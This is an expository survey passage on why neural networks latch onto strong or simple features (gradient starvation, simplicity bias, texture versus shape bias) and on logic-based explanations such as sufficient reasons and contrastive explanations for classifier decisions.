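A more general assumption is that the true rule depends on few features, and Aaronson and colleagues prove that this can guarantee low error beyond the training distribution. Suppose the correct rule uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. With enough examples, any such rule that fits them will very probably have low error on every new distribution that matches the old one on the features that either rule uses, however the other features change. Not knowing in advance which features matter adds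 only a term proportional to k log n to the number of examples needed.

The assumption seems to help in practice. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One model used about 100 of the 711 available columns, and another used about 700. They were almost equally accurate on other Californians, at 87.5 and 87.6 per cent, but on Texans the model with fewer columns scored 86.8 per cent and the other only 77.3 per cent.

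The theorem does not help with the rectangles, however, because "R" and the intended rule together use C, F and R. The guarantee therefore covers only new distributions in which these three properties occur in the same combinations, and just as often, as in training. A single batch of parallelograms breaks this condition. Worse, a learner biased toward fewer features will choose "R" or "F", which use one feature each, over the correct rule, which uses three. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues more generally that a preference for simple rules is a substantive assumption about the world, and that the language used to describe the rules is part of that assumption.

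The opposite preference would have worked here. Suppose a learner considers only rules that require certain properties, such as "F" or "C and R". Six of these rules fit the rectangles and triangles. A learner that picks the rule requiring every property the positive examples share arrives at "C and F and R" without seeing a near miss, much as the textbook learner draws the tightest rectangle. But if every rectangle in the collection happened to be large, and size were among the features, it would wrongly require large size too. Which of the six rules a real network comes closest to depends on the preferences built into its training.

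## How training chooses among features that separate the classes

Training favors some features over others largely because of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Each step computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. No step compares whole rules or checks whether a feature belongs to the concept. A weight grows only in proportion to how much that growth would lower the loss at that moment, so a feature that separates the classes well early in training can leave little error for the others to correct.

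### Two features that both work

In a hypothetical dataset, every example has two features. In class +1 the first feature is 3 and the second is 1, and in class −1 they are −3 and −1. Either feature alone separates the classes perfectly. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a number called a logit,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and it answers +1 if z is positive. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit into a probability for class +1, so a logit of 0 means 50 per cent and a logit of 10 means 99.995 per cent.

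Both weights start at zero. Let m be the logit in favour of the correct class, which is 3w₁ + w₂ for every training example. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

Δw₁ = 3η σ(−m) and Δw₂ = η σ(−m).

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the classifier still assigns to the wrong class. Both steps contain this factor, so the first weight always grows three times as fast as the second, and the weights stay in the ratio 3:1. The first weight also multiplies a feature three times as large, so the contributions to the logit are in the ratio 9:1. When the logit reaches 10, the weights are 3 and 1, and the contributions are 9 and 1.

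Suppose an input has the features 3 and −1, which point to different classes. Its logit is 9 − 1 = 8, so the classifier predicts the first feature's class with 99.97 per cent confidence. If the first feature is missing and the input is (0, 1), the logit is 1 and the classifier still gives the right answer, with 73 per cent confidence. It has learned the second feature, but too weakly to change the prediction when the first feature points to the other class.

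More training hardly helps, because σ(−m) shrinks as the classifier improves. It falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when m is 2, 0.007 when m is 5 and 0.000045 when m is 10. If the data had contained only the second feature, the same amount of training (in very small steps) would have raised its weight to about 7.7 instead of 1.

The stronger feature is not necessarily the more meaningful one. If both features were lengths in centimetres, recording the second in millimetres instead would raise its amplitude from 1 to 10 and change the ratio of their contributions from 9:1 to 9:100.

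### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. If sᵢ is the strength of feature i and zⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

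dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature i leads to a weaker response to feature j. The linear example behaves similarly. At a total logit of 10, the second feature contributes 5 if both amplitudes are 1, but only 1 if the first amplitude is 3. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs with two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

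They also trained a small network on two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

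Another experiment used a coloured version of MNIST in which the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of training examples but in only 10 per cent of test examples. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75 per cent accuracy. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1 per cent on the training data and 23.7 per cent on the test data. The researchers then trained a second network with a penalty on large logits, which, according to their analysis, lets a network learn each feature independently of the others. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent. The second network had also learned colour, since both networks scored 9.4 per cent on blank coloured images, but it had learned the shapes as well. The researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test data, so the result is stronger evidence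 that the training data contained usable shape information than that a developer without that access could have found the right penalty.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) measures gradients directly. Once a network had learned a shortcut that held for most examples, those examples produced almost no gradient, while the minority that contradicted the shortcut produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much.

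The linear example shows why a single counterexample can affect training so much. Suppose the second feature defines the concept, and someone adds the input (3, −1) with the label −1. The classifier gets it wrong with a logit of 8, so the factor in this example's gradient is almost 1, about 22,000 times the factor for an ordinary example. The near misses in the previous section would have the same effect on a network that relied on right angles alone. But a few counterexamples aren't always enough. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, some one-layer networks never stopped relying on the shortcut, and the two groups of examples pulled the networks' weights in nearly opposite directions throughout training.

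### Simple features and complex ones

In the linear example, amplitude determines the outcome. For networks that can learn curved boundaries, a feature's complexity also matters. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines this complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. The paper's simplest feature is a number that is positive in one class and negative in the other, so one threshold separates them. In a "five-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four thresholds.

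One of their datasets had 50 features, one simple and 49 complex (five-slab), and each was sufficient on its own to separate the classes. To find out which features a trained network used, the team replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples, which removed any information they carried about the label. They then measured how well the network's scores ranked one class above the other, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the simple feature reduced this measure to 0.5, while randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the distribution of the logits. The same happened with 249 complex features and one simple one. Yet when the team removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex ones, so they were large enough and had enough examples to learn these features.

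The bias can even lower ordinary test accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, while the complex features could still give 100 per cent. The networks used only the noisy feature and scored 94 to 95 per cent. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not change this.

The same pattern appeared in pictures that joined two images. Pictures in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and those in the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the cars and trucks alone.

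These datasets are artificial because the features of a natural photograph are hard to define exactly. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this point about the earlier evidence in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They also define simplicity bias rigorously and prove it for networks with one hidden layer.

The cause of this bias towards simple solutions is also less certain than the bias itself. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* notes that training methods that do not use gradients also favour simple solutions. One explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so almost any search is more likely to find a simple rule. If so, fading gradients are only part of the cause. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more intricate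 statistics. It adds that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns may be especially common in nature or because of how we collect data.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that even an untrained network gives a good indication of availability. They passed pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures through networks with random weights, then trained a linear decoder to identify each feature from the activity in the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

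Next, they trained networks on pictures in which two features each determined the label. The trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, shape was even harder to decode than in the untrained network, although shape predicted the label perfectly.

A network can also rely on a feature that is easier to extract even when it is less predictive. Hermann and Lampinen built inputs of 32 binary digits. The first half carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the second half carried a harder one that required several layers. When the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time and the hard one 90 per cent, a five-layer network still relied more on the easy one.

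In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the class (its predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (its availability). The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut had the same predictivity or less but up to 64 times the amplitude. Because some reliance on any predictive feature is reasonable, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. With enough amplitude, the networks relied more on the shortcut than on the more predictive core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut, while linear models showed relatively little bias.

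That last result differs from the example with amplitudes 3 and 1 because the features in that example were perfect. With noisy features, some examples remain misclassified, so the gradient does not fade away and training can approach one best pair of weights. If a feature's amplitude doubles, its best weight halves. With perfect features there is no best pair, because larger weights always lower the loss, and the ratio between the two weights depends on the path that training takes from zero.

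Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for very wide, nonlinear two-layer networks. If we multiply each feature's amplitude by a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product. A less predictive feature can therefore have more influence if its amplitude is large enough. The difference between features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so we can use the rule to predict which feature the network favors, but it gives little idea of how strongly.

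The researchers also trained networks on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour made the networks rely more on the bird.

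For rectangles and triangles, whether training selects R, F or the number of corners depends on how easily the network can extract each from pixels. If every rectangle in the collection stood upright, the share of exactly horizontal and vertical strokes might be easier to extract than all three. A network that relied on that share would also classify the L-shape and the square spiral as rectangles.

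### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known evidence from photographs concerns convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks trained on ImageNet 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the score is the share that matched the shape.

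| Observer or network | Shape decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 43% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |

The last row comes from a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. The network's design was unchanged. On ordinary ImageNet, a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the same design on the restyled photographs. Local detail therefore predicts the class so well in ordinary ImageNet that a network has little need to learn whole shapes.

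Many newer networks still score low on this test, typically 20 to 40 per cent according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved gradually, following human vision from birth to age 25. It scored between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings, compared with 34 per cent after standard training. The 70 per cent version was also slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the network with standard training, while the 90 per cent version lost some accuracy.

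Other kinds of training also raise the score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports networks whose choices come close to those of humans, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) finds that vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, tend to use shape by default but can report texture when prompted to. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested several such models on seven kinds of conflict between cues. The models' biases often differed from those of people, and prompting shifted only some of them.

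Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the test because its pictures have the misleading texture in the background as well as on the object, and because people answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled pictures, people and a version of the vision-language model CLIP both kept 76 per cent, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 per cent.

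Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score doesn't measure how well a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. On their own test, which uses cleaner pictures and a different scoring method, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, or practically none, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

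In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends the older conclusion, arguing that some critics mistake sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. He also argues that the texture bias comes from the architecture, so more data will not remove it. This is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' results, because they changed the training and kept the architecture. Their network also improved on a test separate from the disputed score, identifying 36 per cent of abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes, compared with 9 per cent for the standard network.

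Both sides say the standard ResNet-50 relies on small pieces of a picture, whether they call them texture or local shape. Such a network could detect a right angle from a small patch. Whether a shape is closed depends on its whole outline, but a network can use a cue in a small patch instead, as one did in Funke and colleagues' experiment.

### Features that a network represents but does not use

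A network can contain information that has little effect on its answers. Hermann and Lampinen could often partly decode features that their trained networks did not use for classification. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits joined to cars and trucks. It kept only the strongest components of the trained networks and found that the networks generally did respond to the cars and trucks. Because such information is already in the network, retraining only the output layer can sometimes correct a shortcut.

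Retraining the output layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never computed. In the experiment with binary digits, Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it.

### When the bias helps, and when more data changes the choice

The same bias toward strong, simple features helps networks generalise, because it makes a large network less likely to fit accidental details of the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation protects against overfitting when the dominant features are equally reliable in the test data. They illustrate the opposite case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, without learning chess. The researchers see learning the arrows as harmless if the network also learns chess.

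Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when more data should lead a network to a more complex feature. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner pays once to describe its rule and then pays for every label that the rule leaves uncertain. If a rule takes K bits to describe and leaves b bits of uncertainty per label, the total for n examples is

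K + nb.

Suppose a shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time, so that correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, and a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. After about 2,130 examples, the perfect rule gives a shorter total description of the labels. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched between features in the order their theory predicts. They also identify cases where less data is safer, because it keeps a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

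Real networks do not always make the switch. Shah and colleagues' networks stayed with the 95 per cent feature even though they had enough examples to learn the perfect ones separately. Training time can also limit which features a network learns. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained networks on several features of different difficulty and attributes one of the effects it reports to slow optimisation, because with large datasets even the training accuracy stayed low in the time allowed.

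With rectangles and triangles, the theory predicts no switch, because "R" already leaves zero bits of uncertainty per label and is shorter than the intended rule.

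## How logical explanations reveal the features a classifier relies on

When several rules fit the data, a test score can't show which one a network has learned. But for some classifiers, we can write the learned rule as a logical formula. We can then work out which parts of an input were enough to determine the decision and which could have had any value without changing it.

### Implicants and sufficient reasons

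Suppose again that the classifier receives only the three digits for C, F and R. An implicant of its rule is a set of input values that guarantees a yes, whatever the other values are. For the rule "F or R", the set {F, R} is an implicant, but F alone also guarantees a yes. A prime implicant is an implicant that no longer guarantees a yes if we remove any value from it. "F or R" has two prime implicants, {F} and {R}. The intended rule, "C and F and R", has only one, {C, F, R}.

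A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the input's values that guarantees that decision. For a yes, it is a prime implicant that matches the input. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses this term, while other papers call it a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation. A rectangle has the digits 111, so the intended rule has one sufficient reason for accepting it, {C, F, R}, and "F or R" has two, {F} and {R}. Neither {F} nor {R} contains C, so we can tell from this one correctly labeled rectangle that the classifier would have given the same answer if the outline had been open.

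For a triangle (100), the intended rule has two sufficient reasons to answer no, {not F} and {not R}, since a drawing that lacks either property is not a rectangle. The rule "F or R" has only one, {not F, not R}, so it rejects a drawing only if both properties are missing.

Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier for college applications. It admits people who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: good grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but does not have good grades. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam and his work experience, and the exam and his previous application. Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and that two inputs that share a sufficient reason always get the same decision.

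Sufficient reasons can also reveal that a classifier relies on a feature that isn't part of the concept. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes a similar classifier and an applicant, Luna, who has good qualifications and comes from a rich town. All four sufficient reasons for her admission include the rich town. A value that appears in every sufficient reason is necessary, so changing it alone reverses the decision. If Luna had come from a poorer town and nothing else had changed, the classifier would have rejected her.

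One decision does not reveal the whole rule. "F or R" and the rule that accepts everything except triangles have the same sufficient reasons for accepting a rectangle, {F} and {R}. To tell the rules apart, we have to look at another input, such as the letter Z (000). "F or R" rejects it, but the other rule accepts it with the sufficient reason {not C}, so an open outline is enough for it to accept a shape.

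### From a reason to a fooling input

If a set of values guarantees that the classifier outputs yes but does not guarantee that the input falls under the concept, then a fooling input exists. To prove this, let h be the classifier's rule, f the correct labelling and S the set of values. Because S does not guarantee the concept, some input x in the stated set has all the values in S but f(x) = 0. Because S guarantees that the classifier outputs yes, h(x) = 1, so x is a fooling input.

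Conversely, if x is a fooling input, the classifier's yes for x has some sufficient reason S. Since x has all the values in S but does not fall under the concept, S does not guarantee the concept. A classifier therefore has fooling inputs exactly when at least one of its sufficient reasons for a yes does not guarantee the concept.

For "F or R", the reason {F} leads to the W, the leaning parallelogram and the four-sided outline with a gap, all of which have four straight sides. The reason {R} leads to the square spiral, the L-shape and the same outline with a gap. The proof also suggests that such inputs can be built by keeping the values in S and changing the others until a missing property fails. But this requires someone who knows the concept, because the classifier's formula doesn't include the properties it ignores.

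The size of a sufficient reason can prove that a pixel classifier has fooling inputs. A sufficient reason that fixes k of n black-and-white pixels guarantees that the classifier accepts 2^(n−k) pictures. If fewer pictures than that fall under the concept, some of the accepted ones must be fooling inputs. On the 16 by 16 grid, fewer than 10^22 pictures show a filled upright rectangle with up to ten stray pixels. Any sufficient reason that fixes 182 or fewer of the 256 pixels covers at least 2^74 pictures, or about 1.9 × 10^22, so it proves that a classifier for these rectangles has fooling inputs. Reasons in real classifiers can be much smaller, and in one digit classifier three pixels are enough. The count doesn't show what the fooling inputs look like.

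### Contrastive explanations and robustness

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of input values that can be changed to alter the decision. When the intended rule accepts a rectangle, there are three contrastive explanations, {C}, {F} and {R}, because removing any one property changes the answer from yes to no. The rule "F or R" has only one, {F, R}, because the answer changes only when both properties are removed.

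When features have more than two values, changing the features in a contrastive explanation may change the decision for some new values but not others. Darwiche gives the example of a classifier that diagnoses a disease in a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Her weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation. The diagnosis would change if she were underweight and had type O, but not if she were underweight and had type AB.

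The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave some set without one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They derive this from a 1980s result about diagnosing faults in systems, but we can also see it directly. If a set S of features guarantees the decision, every change that reverses the decision must alter something in S, so S hits every contrastive explanation. If S does not guarantee the decision, some change outside S reverses it, and that change contains a contrastive explanation that S does not hit. The sets that guarantee the decision are therefore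 the hitting sets, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons.

The table applies this to four rules that all classify rectangles and triangles perfectly.

| Rule | Sufficient reasons for accepting a rectangle | Contrastive explanations | Changes needed to reverse the decision | Wrongly accepted rows (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and F and R | {C, F, R} | {C}, {F}, {R} | 1 | 0 |
| R | {R} | {R} | 1 | 3 |
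| At least two of the three | {C, F}, {C, R}, {F, R} | {C, F}, {C, R}, {F, R} | 2 | 3 |
| F or R | {F}, {R} | {F, R} | 2 | 5 |

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of changes that would reverse it, which equals the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. The intended rule has the lowest possible robustness, because a rectangle stops being a rectangle as soon as it loses one property. A robustness of 2 or more would mean that the classifier accepts all three near misses. High robustness, which people usually consider a strength, can therefore mean that the classifier ignores a property. Low robustness doesn't prove that the classifier checks every property, since one change also reverses the decision of "R", which ignores two.

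A classifier should ignore some pixel changes, because a rectangle with a speck beside it is still a rectangle. Its answer should change exactly when the correct label does. Some definitions of adversarial examples don't take the correct label into account. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines an adversarial example as any sufficiently close input that gets a different prediction. Under that definition, a rectangle with a small gap cut into its outline would count as an adversarial example if the classifier correctly rejected it.

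### Computing the reasons

A simple procedure finds one sufficient reason. It starts with all the input's values fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, it checks whether any input with the remaining fixed values gets a different decision. If one does, the procedure fixes the freed value again. The values still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. For the classifier "F or R" and a rectangle as input, freeing C, then F, then R gives {R}, because R has to be fixed again. Freeing C, then R, then F gives {F}.

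For a linear classifier, each check is a short sum. In the previous section's example, the strong feature was 3 or −3 and had weight 3, while the weak feature was 1 or −1 and had weight 1. On the input (3, 1), if we fix only the strong feature, the logit is at least 9 − 1 = 8, so the prediction stays +1. If we fix only the weak feature, the logit can fall to 1 − 9 = −8, which flips the prediction. The strong feature is therefore the only sufficient reason, and the weak feature never changes the prediction on inputs with these values, even though it has a nonzero weight.

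In general, each check is a search through an enormous number of inputs. A SAT solver can do this search. It is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. The formula encodes the classifier and is true only for inputs that have the fixed values but get a different decision. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the fixed values guarantee the decision. Related solvers handle formulas with arithmetic or look for the best solution instead of any solution.

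Another approach is to compile the classifier, which means translating it once into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. The pregnancy classifier described earlier starts from a probability of 0.87 before any test. According to Darwiche, any starting probability between 0.684 and 0.970 would lead to the same eight decisions. The compiler also uses such intervals partway through the tests. One pair of results on two of the tests gives a probability of 0.948, and the opposite pair gives 0.924. The remaining test has the same effect on the decision in both cases, so the compiler merges the two branches. The resulting graph of simple questions contains no probabilities and always gives the same answers as the original classifier. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes how such compiled circuits make it efficient to answer questions about explanations and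 robustness.

The difficulty of finding a sufficient reason depends on the classifier. Marques-Silva reports that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the problem is hard in the worst case, but solvers often work in practice. Medium and large neural networks have been a challenge since 2019, and the classifier's size also limits compilation.

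Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also harder than finding one that contains no unnecessary features. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) consider reasons that must hold for every input within a given distance of the original. They prove that, for common neural networks, finding the smallest such reason belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP-complete problems. In the worst case, it is just as hard to find a reason whose size is within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest, where n is the number of input features.

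Contrastive explanations are often easier to find than sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an algorithm can list all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree's decision in polynomial time, which is not true of sufficient reasons. For a broader group of classifiers, Darwiche and Ji can list the shortest contrastive explanations efficiently, but finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard. This is useful because, by duality, the contrastive explanations determine the sufficient reasons. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that using contrastive explanations to find the smallest explanation is often faster than searching for it directly, although this requires finding the smallest hitting set, which is itself NP-hard.

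### Explanations for larger networks

Exact reasons take so much computation to find for large networks that most methods used in practice give up part of the guarantee. Some score each feature instead of identifying a set of feature values. SHAP, a popular example, averages how much the prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known. A SHAP score of zero does not prove that a classifier ignores a feature. Marques-Silva constructs a small model with three features in which one feature alone determines the output for a certain input. That feature scores 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel, while the two irrelevant features score −0.06 and −0.25. Such failures may not be typical, since Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between SHAP's explanations and contrastive ones in their experiments.

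Anchors, another well-known method, looks for a set of values that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when the other values vary at random. Darwiche and Hirth's paper calls such an approximation optimistic if it is a strict subset of a true sufficient reason, and pessimistic if it is a strict superset. An optimistic explanation is more misleading here, because it makes the classifier seem to ignore values it uses. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) computes prime implicants to check explanations of this sort. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) cites it as showing that the sets Anchors returns may not be implicants.

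Bassan and colleagues measured how much digit classifiers' answers depend on how the pixels outside an explanation are changed. They changed those pixels in three ways: by a small attack designed to change the label, by drawing random values, and by setting them all to zero (black). The table shows how often the classifier kept its answer. SIS is another method that searches for small sufficient sets.

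| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Small attack | Random values | All zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Network trained against small attacks | 1.4% | 99.3% | – | – |
| Network trained with random values | 0.7% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Network trained with zeros | 23.7% | – | – | 96.5% |

Anchors' explanations nearly always held under small changes but rarely held when the rest of the picture was black. Calling a set of pixels "sufficient" therefore means little unless we know which inputs it is sufficient for.

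The last three rows show results for Bassan and colleagues' own method, which trains a network to output an explanation along with its prediction. The network gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the pixels with at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network also classifies a second version of the picture, in which only those pixels keep their values. The loss penalises wrong predictions, answers that change on the second version, and large explanations. Producing an explanation takes a tiny fraction of a second, compared with minutes for Anchors and SIS on ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, the explanations contained 0.46 per cent of the picture and withstood the attack 80.9 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by 4.7 per cent.

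These figures come from tests and aren't proofs, since other attacks might succeed where the tested ones failed. The method also changes the classifier it explains, because its loss rewards networks whose answers depend on few pixels. That may be the opposite of what a developer wants if they are worried that the network already relies on too little of the image.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern define an explanation relative to a chosen set of pictures. It is a minimal set of pixel values that brings about the label in every one of those pictures and also plays a part in causing it. A weaker version requires this only with a certain probability, and it has to be used carefully when an event is rare. If nearly all brain scans show no tumour, a single pixel can explain the answer "no tumour" with high probability, because nearly any scan containing that pixel would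 get that answer. Chockler and Halpern suggest calculating the probability from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring it to be very close to 1. They also assume that pixels don't influence one another, which they acknowledge is generally untrue.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this definition in a tool called rex. The tool covers parts of a picture with preset values, checks whether the label stays the same and narrows the visible part down step by step. It needs no access to the network's internals. Its explanations averaged 3 to 5 per cent of the picture, and for a photograph of a ladybug less than 1 per cent was enough. The explanations are sufficient to produce the label but not always minimal, and this sufficiency is guaranteed only with the preset values, not with every way of filling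 in the rest. The guarantee is still convenient, because anyone can look at the covered-up picture and judge whether it still shows the object.

A further approach looks for prime implicants inside the network. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, work with the units of the second-to-last layer, each of which outputs a number between 0 and 1. The last layer is linear, so the check is a sum, as it was for the strong and weak features. Let x_q be the output of unit q, let Δ_q be how much more weight that unit has for the predicted class than for a rival class, and let δ be the difference between the two classes' constant terms. If we fix the units in a set S and let the others take their worst values, the predicted class leads by

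δ + Σ x_q Δ_q (over q in S) + Σ min(0, Δ_q) (over q outside S).

The algorithm removes units from S as long as this number stays positive for every rival class. On pictures of cats, dogs and birds, the resulting sets averaged between 354 and 434 of the 512 units, depending on the order of removal. The quicker orders took about 5 or 6 milliseconds, and the one that gave the smallest sets took 331 milliseconds.

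This guarantee is exact and also applies to pictures, so any picture that gives the units in S the same outputs will get the same class. But the sets are large, probably in part because the calculation allows combinations of outputs that no picture produces. The units also may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Hoarau and colleagues trace the selected units back to regions of the picture and show these as a heatmap, but the proof covers only the units, not the highlighted pixels.

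### Inputs that never occur

A common objection to exact reasons is that they must hold for every conceivable input, including inputs that could never occur. Suppose a medical classifier has one feature for "pregnant" and another for "woman". The guarantee has to cover pregnant patients who are not women, so a sufficient reason might include "woman" only to exclude cases that don't exist. The fooling input in our proof might also be one that could never occur.

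Gorji and Rubin respond by specifying which inputs are possible and requiring the guarantee only for those. They prove that for every sufficient reason computed without such constraints, there is one computed with them that is the same or more general. The shortest reason therefore never gets longer, and it can get much shorter. For example, a rule might require n features in a domain where the first feature never occurs without all the others. The only sufficient reason for a yes without the constraint contains all n values, but with the constraint the first value is enough. Existing tools can compute the constrained reasons, because these are the ordinary sufficient reasons of "if κ then φ", where κ is the formula for the possible inputs and φ is the classifier's rule.

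They tested this on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. For one patient, the path through the tree contained five conditions. The sufficient reason without constraints contained four, including "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". Because each patient belongs to exactly one age group, the single condition "in age group 1" can replace those two, which leaves three conditions. However, the shorter reason covers fewer patients because it excludes groups 2 to 5. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) also discards impossible inputs, and it greatly reduces the number of explanations by keeping only those that no other explanation covers.

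With constraints, a reason can look strange and still be correct. Gorji and Rubin also trained a classifier to recognise finished games of noughts and crosses that the player using X had won. With the rules of play as constraints, one sufficient reason was that three particular squares were empty and a corner held an O. This reason includes no X, but a finished game with three empty squares can't be a draw, and O can't have won in that position, so X must have. A short reason under constraints therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores everything else, because the constraints may guarantee other facts the classifier relies on.

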